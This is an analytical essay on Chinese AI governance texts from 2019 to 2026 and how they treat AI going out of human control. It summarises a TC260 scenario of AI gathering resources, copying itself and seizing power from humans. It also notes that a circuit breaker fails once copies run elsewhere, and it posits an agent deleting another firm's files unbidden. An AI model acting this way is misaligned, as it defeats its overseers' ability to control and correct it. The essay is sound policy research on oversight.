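The Ethical Norms no longer mention more advanced AI. The nearest provision is Article 8, one of the management norms. According to the translation that AGORA hosts, managers should study and judge potential risks in AI development, monitor and evaluate risks systematically, set up an effective early warning mechanism, and become better at controlling and dealing with AI's ethical risks. The committee did not specify what the mechanism should detect or whom it should alert.

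Two phrases in Article 8 come from the Communist Party's vocabulary. "Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) means preparing for the worst outcome while working for the best. The call to judge the potential risks of AI's development echoes Xi Jinping's 2018 speech to the Politburo. Xi linked that task with keeping AI controllable, but the committee put the judgement of risks in Article 8 and control in Article 3(4).

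Article 8 is broad enough to cover AGI. An official who feared that a future system might escape control could cite the article as a reason to monitor laboratories. But its final phrase refers to "ethical risks", a term that Chinese writers also use for bias and invasions of privacy. The article is about AI development in general, whereas the committee's principle VIII had singled out machines more advanced than those of the day.

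Under Article 3(6), on ethical literacy, everyone should understand ethical issues objectively and "not underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks". The committee did not explain which exaggerations it meant. It may have had in mind fear of runaway machines, given Li Renhan's remark to China Daily in 2019, or alarm about unemployment or surveillance. Both sceptics and people who take the danger of AGI seriously can cite the article, since it warns against both errors. Under Article 5, officials should understand both the potential and the limitations of AI and should not lose touch with reality, which supports the sceptics somewhat more.

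The committee did not withdraw its 2019 sentence, so principle VIII still applied after September 2021. The 18 specific norms contain no guidance on how to carry out that part of the principle.

### Chinese experts on AGI in 2020 and 2021

Huang Tiejun, a member of the committee, co-wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which appeared in a Chinese engineering journal. The paper warns that humanity might face major risks in an age of AGI from three sources: models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. It proposes assessing an AGI by its capabilities, motives and behaviour. It calls for strict limits on an AGI's underlying values during research, and for people to select its motives and give it human values once it is in use. The committee's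 text of the same year contains nothing about a machine's motives.

In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk", 2020), Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, surveyed the Chinese literature. Wang found that it mostly confined AI risk to data, algorithms and information security, and that it mixed risk with ethics, which made people take the risks less seriously. Wang divided strong AI into two types. The first is a machine that becomes conscious and sets out to control humanity, which he considered a philosophical idea that could not be realised. The second is a system that forms its own goals and acts on them outside its original design. Wang expected this second type to appear, given enough time, and described seven ways it could arise, including repeated self-improvement and learning among groups of AI systems.

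On this account, a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, so the common objection that machines lack consciousness is not a reason to dismiss the subject. Wang cited the Asilomar principles as a detailed set of safety rules, but complained that most ethical principles were hard to put into practice and set neither clear limits on conduct nor penalties. The committee's own text of the following year has all these shortcomings.

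At least one official body also mentioned AGI by name. CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research laboratory of JD.com, published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* in July 2021, two months before the Ethical Norms. CSET, which translated the white paper, summarises its recommendations as more legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial AI insurance and "a cautious approach" to AGI research. MacroPolo (2021), a think tank that follows China's economy, called it China's first high-profile white paper on trustworthy AI and noted that CAICT often represents its ministry's position.

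Caution about AGI was a side issue in the white paper. In the preface, CAICT and JD Explore Academy name stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns. The technical recommendations mainly cover ways to withstand attacks, such as federated learning (training a model without gathering everyone's data in one place). "Cautious" could mean afraid of what AGI might do, or reluctant to spend money on a distant goal. The advice still goes further than that of BAAI, which encouraged research on the risks of AGI but did not comment on the pace of AGI research.

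### Zeng Yi's survey on strong AI

Zeng's research centres ran an online survey on strong AI, defined as AGI and superintelligence together, while the Governance Committee was preparing the Ethical Norms. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid responses, collected between 18 May and 14 July 2021. Zeng and Sun shared the link on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and anyone with a phone or computer could answer the 13 questions. AI scholars and developers made up 29 per cent of respondents, people from other natural sciences 27 per cent, and scholars of the humanities and social sciences 5 per cent. The rest had other professions. Sixty-three respondents held honours from BAAI or one of three national computing, automation and AI societies.

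| Opinion | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI can be achieved | over 76% | 80.65% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 per cent of them thought both that strong AI should be developed and that it would threaten human existence. Their hopes for higher productivity and an easier life partly explain this. About 69 per cent also thought that humans and strong AI could live together in harmony. Scholars of the humanities and social sciences were the least enthusiastic, but 63.64 per cent of this small group (about 35 people out of 55) still wanted strong AI.

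The survey also included an open question about the risks of strong AI. Respondents most often said that it might be uncontrollable, and linked this to machines challenging or even destroying humanity. Many also mentioned unemployment and inequality, and some feared "machine tyranny". Respondents with honours gave reasons such as competition for resources and people's inability to constrain the machines' behaviour. Chinese respondents raised these concerns, which are classic ones in AI safety research, a few months before the committee published the human control clause.

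The sample was not random, so the percentages do not represent Chinese opinion. People who answer a questionnaire about strong AI are probably more interested in it than most, and many of these respondents worked in science. The questions may also have prompted worries that respondents would not otherwise have raised. Zeng and Sun write that strong AI and AGI were much less familiar in 2021 than when they published the results.

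Their findings on timing are less reliable. The most popular single date for strong AI was 2050. They also report that 89 per cent of respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, and compare this with a foreign survey in which AI experts gave a 90 per cent chance of strong AI by 2109. The two figures are not comparable, because "after 2120" could mean the year 3000. The 89 per cent only shows how many respondents chose any of the date options.

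Zeng and Sun concluded that a ban on developing strong AI would go against the majority's wishes, but that research on its ethics should start before it exists. They wanted strong AI to develop towards "safety, controllability, and trustworthiness", and the last two terms match the heading of Article 3(4). So by 2023 Zeng, at least, was willing to apply the committee's vocabulary to AGI and superintelligence, though this does not show that his colleagues meant it that way in 2021. In a later survey by one of Zeng's centres, cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, 27.4 per cent of respondents supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

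### Why the committee stopped naming advanced AI

The documents support only one explanation for the absence of AGI. According to the ministry's announcement, in CSET's translation, the drafters considered the concerns of "today's society", such as privacy and bias. People were already experiencing these problems in 2021, whereas most of Zeng's respondents thought AGI was at least a decade away. The announcement explains what the committee included, but it does not show that anyone proposed a passage on AGI or that the committee rejected one.

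A research institute can raise a speculative question with little risk, but if a ministry's committee did so, companies and foreign governments might conclude that Beijing expected superintelligence or was planning to build it. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. It fits the first step well, because in June 2019 the committee left out terms that Zeng had used a few weeks earlier. The CAICT white paper is evidence against a general official reluctance to mention AGI, although a think tank's analysis carries less weight than norms addressed to the whole country.

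The government's campaign against large technology companies, which began in late 2020, is another possible influence. Shen's newspaper report presented the norms in this context, and Article 14 forbids companies to disrupt the market through data or platform monopolies. But BAAI's "Open and Share" principle and the committee's own principle III had already called for avoiding such monopolies in 2019. The campaign may explain why "avoid" became "must not". Both the campaign and the new privacy law could help to explain why the committee gave people the rights to refuse an AI service and to leave it. The campaign would explain the silence on AGI only if it had taken up all of the drafters' attention, and nobody has reported that.

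The form of the document may have mattered as much as politics. The committee arranged its specific norms by activity, and nobody supplied or used AGI in 2021, so only managers and developers could have had duties concerning it. Wang's complaint about mixing risk with ethics is consistent with this explanation, since a code written around products and users has no obvious place for a machine that nobody has built. This explanation is also an inference, but it assumes nothing about what officials wanted to hide, and it fits with principle VIII remaining in place.

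Any official reluctance to use such terms has since weakened. TC260 addressed the dangers of more autonomous AI in its 2024 and 2025 safety frameworks. In July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) published a Fudan University report on changing risks and ethical responses in "the age of superintelligence" (超级智能时代), for a forum at the World AI Conference.

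## What Chinese documents meant by loss of control

The word 失控 (loss of control) does not appear in any of the three sets of principles. How much its absence matters depends on what the word meant in China between 2019 and 2021, and on who was using it. In those years an industry alliance, a ministry's think tank, several researchers and very probably the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 wrote about AI going out of control, but they did not all have the same danger in mind.

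### An everyday word with two meanings

失控 combines "lose" and "control", and Chinese speakers use it for skidding cars and lost tempers as readily as for machines. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, starts from this everyday usage in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Li treats loss of control as the opposite of control, which means steering or managing something so that it stays within bounds. For Li, the word can mean either that a person or machine stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people lose their ability to operate and manage it.

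These two kinds of loss of control can be called deviation and escape. A translation program that starts inserting insults has deviated, but its operator can switch it off in seconds. A trading program whose only administrator has died may work exactly as designed and still be impossible for anyone to stop. The worst accidents combine both, as in the 2019 airliner crash that Liu Lu and colleagues described. That aircraft had no advanced AI, so even fairly simple machines can escape control. More capable systems matter because they might stay beyond human control for longer, perhaps permanently.

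Deviation and escape also call for different remedies. Testing, sturdier software and monitoring help against deviation. People facing escape need a way to interrupt the system even when it does not respond as it should, and they may need to decide against building some systems at all. The remedies a document proposes are therefore often a better guide to the intended meaning than the word 失控 itself.

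### The takeover clause in the Joint Pledge

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance came closest to a rule against loss of control in 2019. In New America's translation, Article 5 of its draft Joint Pledge is headed "Secure/safe and controllable". Companies and institutes that sign should keep their systems safe, reliable and controllable throughout their working lives. They should assess potential risks and keep improving the systems' maturity, robustness and resistance to tampering. They should also make sure that humans can supervise a system and take it over promptly, "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control".

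The order of events in that last part suggests deviation. The system goes out of control, a person takes over, and the takeover limits the harm. This works only if the system still accepts commands, as a car does when the driver takes the wheel from its driver-assistance software. If the alliance had meant a machine that nobody could stop, prompt takeover would not have been a remedy, because people could no longer take over. One could also read the clause as a precaution, under which the ability to take over prevents escape. On either reading, the alliance was thinking of particular systems in use and assumed that good design would let people take control of them.

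The most important word for control in Article 5 is "promptly". A late takeover would not have helped the pilots in 2019, and none of the three sets of principles sets a standard for how quickly humans should intervene. The alliance also gave the duty to the people who build and run systems, whereas the Governance Committee's principles include a right to suspend an AI system but no duty to build a working switch for doing so. Under Article 11, signatories would help to make controllability measurable and develop ways to assess it, which again treats control as a quality of a product. Under Article 14, they would continue research on the potential risks of AI development, but the article doesn't name any.

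The pledge may have had a final version. A blue paper that CAICT published in December 2020 lists it among China's ethical codes and dates its release to August 2019, after the comment period closed. CAICT helped found the alliance, so its date deserves some weight. But the blue paper mentions the pledge in only one sentence, which does not show whether Article 5 changed after the consultation.

### CAICT's papers of 2018 and 2020

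CAICT's 2018 white paper on AI security predates all of these ethical texts. In New America's excerpts, it has six categories of risk (cybersecurity, data, algorithms, information, society and national security), none of which is loss of control. The society category covers structural unemployment, effects on ethics and possible injury to people. CAICT's researchers knew of the fear of losing control, since they referred to the Asilomar principles, and they recommended making AI more consistent with human values and avoiding an arms race between countries. But they traced the present dangers to AI's immaturity and to malicious use.

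In the same paper, "controllable" mostly refers to industry, in the sense of strategic control over a supply chain. The paper calls for secure and controllable development of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms, so that China can solve the "stranglehold" problem in the foundations of AI.

Two years later, CAICT's security institute did use 失控. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI Security Framework"), the blue paper that dates the pledge, worked with Baidu, Tencent, the security companies 360 and RealAI, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau. One of the three challenges they described was the serious harm that could follow when AI applications go out of control (应用失控风险). They gave three kinds of harm:

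- **The environment:** systems in farming, chemical plants or the nuclear industry run abnormally or come under attack, and damage soil, sea or air.
- **People and property:** self-driving cars, drones, medical robots or financial software run abnormally.
- **State and society:** criminals use face- and voice-swapping software to fake news videos of political leaders, which could cause unrest.

The deepfake example does not fit either meaning well, because the software does what its user wants. People's use of it has gone out of control. Wei and colleagues noticed this difference, since they later left misuse to the law and industry regulators. Their framework covers loss of control over an application's behaviour and decisions only when it results directly from faults in infrastructure or design.

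AI safety researchers have long studied one of those faults. If a designer gives an algorithm the wrong objective function (the quantity it tries to maximise), the algorithm may harm its surroundings while carrying out its task. Wei and colleagues classed the result as "uncontrollable behaviour that deviates from expectations" (偏离预期的不可控行为). Here "uncontrollable" describes unintended behaviour. Wei and colleagues did not suggest that such an algorithm would resist correction.

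The documents' response procedures also treated loss of control as an incident that an operator can prepare for, end and report on. They listed "behaviour going out of control" (行为失控) next to data leaks as a type of security incident. Specialists were to establish how far the incident had spread, how serious it was and what had caused it, and then return the application to normal operation. Recommended precautions included isolation, redundancy, monitoring and a "circuit breaker" (安全熔断) that activates in an emergency. A self-driving car, for example, should fall back in stages so that the human gets control in time.

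Wei and colleagues also drew on the ethical codes for six security goals, one of which is that AI functions should be "reliable and controllable". This meant that a system should always produce the expected results under specified conditions and always remain under the control of its human operator (一直处于人类操作员控制之下). Nine months later, the Governance Committee used almost the same words in the human control clause, but referred only to humans where CAICT had specified the operator. The threats CAICT describes in the same paragraph are adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) and backdoors hidden in algorithms. An official think tank could therefore call for constant human control in December 2020 and mean that hackers must not be able to trick the system.

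This shows that the wording was available in an ordinary security context, so "always under human control" need not imply a fear of machines with aims of their own. It does not prove that the committee meant the same, and nobody has shown that it borrowed the phrase. Research at the time also supports the security reading. CAICT counted papers on eight leading topics in AI security, and adversarial examples came first with 17,370, followed by data poisoning, explainable models and backdoors. None of the eight topics concerned keeping a system open to interruption.

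### TC260's guide of January 2021

On 5 January 2021, a month after CAICT's paper and eight months before the Ethical Norms, TC260 issued a practice guide on preventing the ethical security risks of AI (人工智能伦理安全风险防范指引). According to SESEC, the guide is for organisations and individuals who research, design, manufacture or deploy AI. It has sections on definitions and risks, and a longer one on prevention, which covers basic requirements, research, design and manufacture, deployment, and use by customers, in that order. Earlier Chinese AI standards had mostly been about technology and its applications.

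Xu (2021) reported in *Artificial intelligence developers, suppliers in China receive guidelines on ethical risks* that TC260 based the guide on a 2019 document promoting fairness, security and privacy. That description fits the Governance Principles. If Xu meant them, the guide was an early attempt to turn the Governance Committee's eight principles into instructions for engineers. But practice guides are advisory, and TC260's May 2026 guide on AI ethics also creates no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*.

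The risks mentioned in SESEC's English summary include harm to social values, infringement of individual rights, damage to fairness and justice, and blurred responsibility. Four years later, in April 2025, the China Center for Information Industry Development, another research institute under the industry ministry, published *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* ("Research on the Ethical Risks and Governance of AI"). It names four very similar ethical risks, which are infringement (侵权性), discrimination (歧视性), social risk (社会性) and responsibility (责任性), and also lists loss of control (失控性).

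The first four match SESEC's one to one, so it is very likely that all five come from TC260's guide and that loss-of-control risk (失控性风险) was an official category by January 2021. The institute may instead have added the fifth after TC260 published its first AI safety framework in 2024, but official bodies in China tend to reuse each other's lists, and the five names follow a single pattern.

If the category does date from 2021, it helps to explain the structure of the Ethical Norms. Three of the six basic norms correspond to risks on the list, with fairness matching discrimination, privacy matching infringement, and responsibility matching blurred responsibility. The fourth norm, on controllability, would then be the committee's response to loss of control. On this reading, the committee had loss of control in mind but named only the remedy, as it did with several other risks. The correspondence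 is suggestive, but fairness, privacy and accountability appear in nearly every code of AI ethics, and the ministry's announcement of the Norms mentions only public concerns such as privacy and bias.

The name 失控性风险 alone does not make clear which meaning TC260 intended. The 2025 study describes people losing their ability to control AI, which is close to escape, but it was written after several years of public debate about that possibility. A reader in 2021 who knew CAICT's paper could have taken the term to cover a malfunctioning drone.

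### Researchers who meant escape

Some Chinese researchers clearly meant that AI might escape human control. In 2021, Liu and colleagues, including Huang Tiejun of the Governance Committee, warned of uncontrollable autonomous consciousness (自主意识的不可控性). The journal printed their paper in a series on AI security and "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) development. In the series title, the same two words, 自主 and 可控, refer to Chinese industry's goal of independence from foreign suppliers.

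In 2020 Wang Yanyu, who expected some AI systems to form goals outside their original design, argued that existing governance could hardly contain the growth of such risks. Wang's reasons were that ethical constraints fail, companies do not regulate themselves effectively, terrorists can use the technology, and scientists resist putting any field of innovation off limits. The first two reasons apply directly to the Beijing Principles, the Governance Principles and the Joint Pledge, which rely on ethical commitments and self-regulation.

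At least one member of the Governance Committee therefore knew the stronger meaning while the committee was writing the Ethical Norms. Huang and his co-authors, however, were discussing future AGI, and they wrote as engineers advising on research strategy. Officials who wanted a code for the products of 2021 could agree with the whole paper and still leave the subject out.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

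TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024, explicitly describes AI escaping human control. The framework pairs a list of risks with technical countermeasures, then gives advice for governments, companies and users. Its ethical risks include discrimination, disruption of the social order, and AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". In this last scenario, an AI system acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power, and attempts to seize control from humans.

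Elsewhere in the same framework, "loss of control" has the milder meaning of malfunction. In finance, energy, transport or medicine, improper use of AI or an outside attack can lead to degraded performance, interruptions and loss of control. This is close to how CAICT's researchers used the term in 2020. TC260 classed malfunction as a "real-world risk" and the seizure of control as an "ethical risk", which looks backwards to most English readers. The classification affects how one reads Article 8 of the Ethical Norms, which tells officials to improve their handling of "ethical risks", because by 2024, at least, that phrase was broad enough to include machines taking over.

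The countermeasures in version 1.0 were thin. Against ethical risks, TC260 recommended filtering training data to prevent discrimination, and efficient emergency controls for AI in government departments, critical information infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety and health. These controls depend on where a system is used, so they would not cover an experimental model in a laboratory, even if it were far more capable than the software in a power station. TC260 also proposed that developers register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, and that those systems have safety protection from design to maintenance. This would partly fill the gap, but TC260 did not say what the threshold was.

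Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, issued jointly with China's computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guided the work and that Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. The framework is not binding. Its account of escape from human control, which Tsinghua CISS quotes in both languages, keeps the 2024 sequence and adds as a trigger that AI might make a sudden, unexpected leap (跃迁) in intelligence. The Chinese text begins with "cannot be ruled out" (不排除), which the English reduces to "may".

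Self-awareness has moved into the heading of the risk, which begins "Emergence of AI self-awareness". This wording is unfortunate if TC260 wanted officials to take the danger seriously, because it invites the objection that machines will never be conscious. Wang had answered that objection in 2020.

Version 2.0 has much more on prevention. Besides the human control system, the circuit breakers and "one-click control", TC260 added an appendix on trustworthy AI that puts loss of control first. Developers should also test regularly whether a model could lead to loss of control. The English version says they are "required" to do so, but the Chinese has no such word and only describes them as testing. Another passage calls for strict prevention of 失控风险 ("loss-of-control risks") that threaten human survival and development. The English version translates this term as "uncontrolled risks", so a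 reader without Chinese would miss one of the document's plainest statements about loss of control.

These measures work best early. A circuit breaker stops a system on machines that its operator runs. If the AI had already copied itself to other companies' servers, as in TC260's own scenario, the breaker would stop only the copy on the operator's machines. Regular testing could catch the ability to self-replicate before release if the tests were good enough, but Sheehan and Singer note that China's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind America's.

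| Text | What goes wrong | Meaning | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Pledge, Article 5 (2019) | A system in use goes out of control | Deviation | Supervision and prompt takeover |
| CAICT's framework (2020) | Applications malfunction or pursue a wrongly defined objective | Deviation | Circuit breakers, handover to a human, incident response |
| Liu and colleagues (2021) | AGI develops a consciousness that people cannot control | Escape | Limits on its values, selection of its motives |
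| Framework 1.0, real-world risks (2024) | Misuse or attack disrupts a system | Deviation | Limits on what the service can do |
| Framework 1.0, ethical risks (2024) | AI gathers resources, copies itself and tries to seize control | Escape | Emergency controls in key sectors |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Escape | Final human decision, one-click control, regular testing |

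Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer for version 2.0, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of its most important changes and thought it brought existential risks into policy. Sheehan and Singer are more cautious. They note that the framework covers nearly thirty risks without clearly ranking them, and that control of politically sensitive content has so far been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. They also note that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Communist Party's control. Because the party wants to direct everything important in the country, it has its own reason to worry about losing control of AI, whatever its officials think about the future of humanity.

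### The Tsinghua definition

Tsinghua CISS put Li's glossary entry online on 20 January 2026, about four months after version 2.0. The Chinese text states that no definition of 失控 in the context of AI yet exists in Chinese literature, a claim that is hard to defend. The English version says only that there is no "established" definition.

The entry itself contains a counterexample. Li quotes an account of "behavioural loss of control" from a 2025 white paper on AI agents, in which an agent leaves its preset course because of a mismatched objective, a failure in managing resources or a drift as it evolves, with unpredictable physical consequences. This defines one type of 失控 and closely resembles what CAICT had described in 2020. TC260's 2021 guide, which Li does not mention, very likely has loss-of-control risk among its categories, so its definitions or list of risks would be the obvious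 place to look for another counterexample. The English claim that Chinese writers had several accounts of the term and had not agreed on one holds up better.

Under Li's own definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise and intervene in its operation. Because either condition is enough, the definition is very broad. A spam filter that deletes an invoice has failed to do what people intended, so it is out of control in the same sense as a system that is copying itself across the internet. If every loss of control under this definition had to be reported to a regulator, most reports would concern trivial cases.

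It is also too narrow for one of Li's examples. In version 2.0, TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that extremists could learn from a model how to make such weapons. The model might work as intended, under full supervision, while it answered their questions. In this case people lose control of dangerous information, as with CAICT's deepfakes.

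Li then turns to international law, where courts have used two tests to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. A state has "overall control" if it pays, trains or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. Li suggests applying both tests to AI by analogy. If an AI agent running overnight deleted another firm's files without being told to, the company that set up the agent and planned its work would have had overall control but not effective control.

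The analogy is useful for deciding who should pay for the files, but less useful for deciding whether anyone could have saved them, because both tests concern what the company organised or ordered, not whether it could have stopped the agent. Under the stricter test, no agent that chooses its own steps would be under effective control, even if it had a perfectly reliable off switch.

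## How the human control clause passed into diplomacy and regulation

While Chinese specialists argued about what losing control of AI means, officials were repeating the requirement that AI stay under human control to audiences the Governance Committee had not written for. Diplomats took it to the United Nations in December 2021. Regulators put parts of Article 3(4) of the Ethical Norms into binding rules, usually without mentioning the norms and sometimes for their own reasons.

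### Three diplomatic papers

On 13 December 2021, eleven weeks after the committee issued the Ethical Norms, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called the paper China's first proposal for regulating military uses of AI and the first of its kind under the convention (Xinhua, 2021).

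China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version as *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Three of its provisions closely resemble the Ethical Norms. Relevant weapon systems "must be under human control". Countries must make efforts to "ensure human suspension at any time", and "suspension" is closer to 中止 in Article 3(4) than CSET's "terminate" is. Countries should also regard the human as "the final subject of responsibility", a slightly different English rendering of the ultimate responsible entity in Article 3(5).

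The ministry left out the rights to refuse an AI service and to leave an interaction, since a person targeted by a weapon can do neither. It also narrowed "AI" to "relevant weapon systems" without defining "relevant", so a government could argue that a particular weapon falls outside the rule. The official English text does not include "always". Under it, countries should arrange "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, but only after considering the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics, so an air-defence system with seconds to react might need very little interaction.

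"Control" here means command, in that people direct a machine and can stop it. The ministry was mainly concerned with dangers between states, such as miscalculation, escalation and an arms race. It also wanted countries to avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences, a precaution that the Ethical Norms do not include.

China broadened the subject in November 2022 with a position paper on AI ethics. In AGORA's English text, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) says governments should require research and development bodies to "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans". The clause now covered all AI and again included "always". The paper omitted the rights that surrounded the clause in Article 3(4) and the statement that humans are ultimately responsible, although it still called on governments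 to set up accountability mechanisms. AGORA wrongly marks the paper as "enacted", since it is a statement of China's views to other governments.

The diplomats clearly worked from the Ethical Norms. They asked governments to prepare for worst-case scenarios and build an early warning mechanism, as in Article 8, and to "gradually" make AI verifiable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy, as in Article 12. They also repeated the military paper's warning against premature use, in the same sentence as the human control clause. Together, the two phrases suggest that a laboratory should hold back a technology it cannot yet control. This precaution is stronger than anything in Article 3(4), which concerns systems already in use. However, the same sentence weakens the precaution, because governments are to require that laboratories act "voluntarily" and through self-discipline.

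In October 2023 China published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which restores the committee's exact wording, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"). The duty again falls on research and development bodies. In the same sentence, they are also to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve the truthfulness and accuracy of data, and build AI that is auditable, open to supervision, traceable and trustworthy. The sentence thus combines the 2021 clause with a list from principle V of the 2019 Governance Principles, where those last four qualities appear in the same order.

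| | Ethical Norms (September 2021) | Military paper (December 2021) | Ethics paper (November 2022) | Initiative (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What humans control | AI | "relevant weapon systems" | AI | AI |
| Who must ensure it | not specified | countries | research and development bodies, at governments' demand | research and development bodies |
| Halting a system | right to suspend at any time | efforts to ensure suspension at any time | no mention | no mention |
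| Refusing or leaving | yes | no | no | no |
| Humans finally responsible | yes | yes | no | no |

In the 2023 Initiative, the clause's position favours the engineering sense of control, in which a system works as designed, because everything else in the sentence is a property of software or data. The clause is part of a proposal for testing and assessing AI by level of risk. The Initiative drops the earlier warning about premature use, and its only request on military AI is that countries, especially large ones, be prudent and responsible. Much of the rest concerns relations between states, including respect for sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI, and opposition to blocking other countries' supply chains.

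The repetition is weaker evidence of growing concern than it may seem, because Chinese officials prefer wording that superiors have already approved and can copy a phrase from paper to paper without reconsidering it. The change of addressee was probably more deliberate, since a right to log out of a chatbot is a matter for domestic law, while a system's developers largely determine whether anyone can control it.

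### The off-switch for recommendation algorithms

On 27 August 2021, before the Governance Committee issued its Ethical Norms on 25 September, the Cyberspace Administration of China released draft rules on recommendation algorithms. The draft would give users the right to turn recommendations off easily and change the tags that platforms attach to users. CGTN's *Chinese regulator moves to allow internet users to switch off algorithms* (2021) links the draft to users' complaints about privacy and security. The public could comment until 26 September. The off-switch cannot have come from Article 3(4) of the norms, because the draft came first, though the committee may have taken the idea from the draft.

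The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) note in the commentary to their translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, that more authorities, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, would now help to administer them. Article 17, as summarised in China Briefing's *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, requires platforms to offer either options that do not rely on the user's profile or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. The platform can choose between the two, so a video app could comply by showing everyone the same popular clips, which an algorithm would still select.

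The rule had a visible effect. In one article, a Chinese writer reported that many common apps now had a setting to turn off personalised recommendations. The writer tested it on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and on the shopping site Taobao. Interpret: China, a translation project of an American think tank, published the article in Chinese and English.

The rules were not only meant to protect users. The OECD, which keeps a database of AI policies, also lists among their objectives that recommendation services should follow the "mainstream value orientation" and spread "positive energy", two phrases from the Communist Party's vocabulary for acceptable content. The rules thus provide for human control by both users, who can turn the algorithm off, and the state, which can influence what it recommends.

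### How ethics review works

China's fullest attempt to turn AI ethics into procedure came through science regulation. After a 2022 policy document on science ethics, the government issued trial measures in 2023 for ethics review in all fields of science and technology. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) explains that under these measures, institutions review their own projects and outside experts re-examine high-risk ones. The 2023 high-risk list already included AI that can mobilise public opinion, make highly autonomous decisions or closely combine people and machines.

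Regulators then wrote separate measures for AI. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft that the industry ministry posted on 7 August 2025. The draft had eleven issuing bodies, and the final version had ten. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments jointly* (2026) dates the adoption to 20 March 2026. The ministry announced the measures on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They took effect on the day of issue.

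The measures cover AI research, development and similar activities in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The person in charge of a project applies to the ethics committee of their own organisation. If it has none, or the committee is not up to the task, the application goes to a service centre, a specialised review body under official supervision. Developers without an employer must hire such a centre themselves.
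2. The applicant submits a project plan, a risk assessment and a written promise to comply. The plan covers funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods and intended users. The risk assessment must come with arrangements for monitoring and emergencies.
3. At least five committee members meet, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee.
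4. If the project is on the re-examination list, the organisation also applies for an expert review after passing the first one. Centrally owned companies and institutions directly under central authorities apply to the relevant ministry, and everyone else applies to the provincial authorities. A panel checks whether the committee's opinion was compliant and reasonable, and replies within 30 days.
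5. The committee or service centre makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion.
6. The committee normally checks approved projects at least once a year, or every six months if they are on the list. It can suspend or terminate a project when the risks change.

Two members can handle a low-risk project under a simplified procedure, and in a public emergency a committee should generally finish within 72 hours. China Electronics News, in an official explanation of the measures, gives the three kinds of development that need expert re-examination:

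- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions, life or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

The last category comes closest to the concern about machines acting without people. The AI agent that works on a company's servers overnight is highly autonomous, and 安全 can mean security as well as safety, so a developer who gives it access to important servers might have to seek re-examination. But the measures are aimed at developers, and the company that buys the finished agent has no clear duty to have it reviewed. A developer of a very capable general-purpose model might also avoid this category by not naming any dangerous setting for it.

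Such a model could instead fall into the public-opinion category. However, recommendation algorithms, deepfake tools and generative AI that already need registration, filing or approval may be exempt from expert re-examination if that process covers ethical compliance. Public chatbots are likely candidates for the exemption. It spares companies duplicate paperwork, but it also means that the experts may never review some of the most capable systems.

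The committee is part of the organisation that wants the project approved. The measures require the organisation to let it work independently. They also bar a service centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project, a safeguard absent from the 2025 draft. The final version is milder in other places. The draft required applicants to assess risks from misuse and abuse as well as from intended use, but the final version mentions only the expected application.

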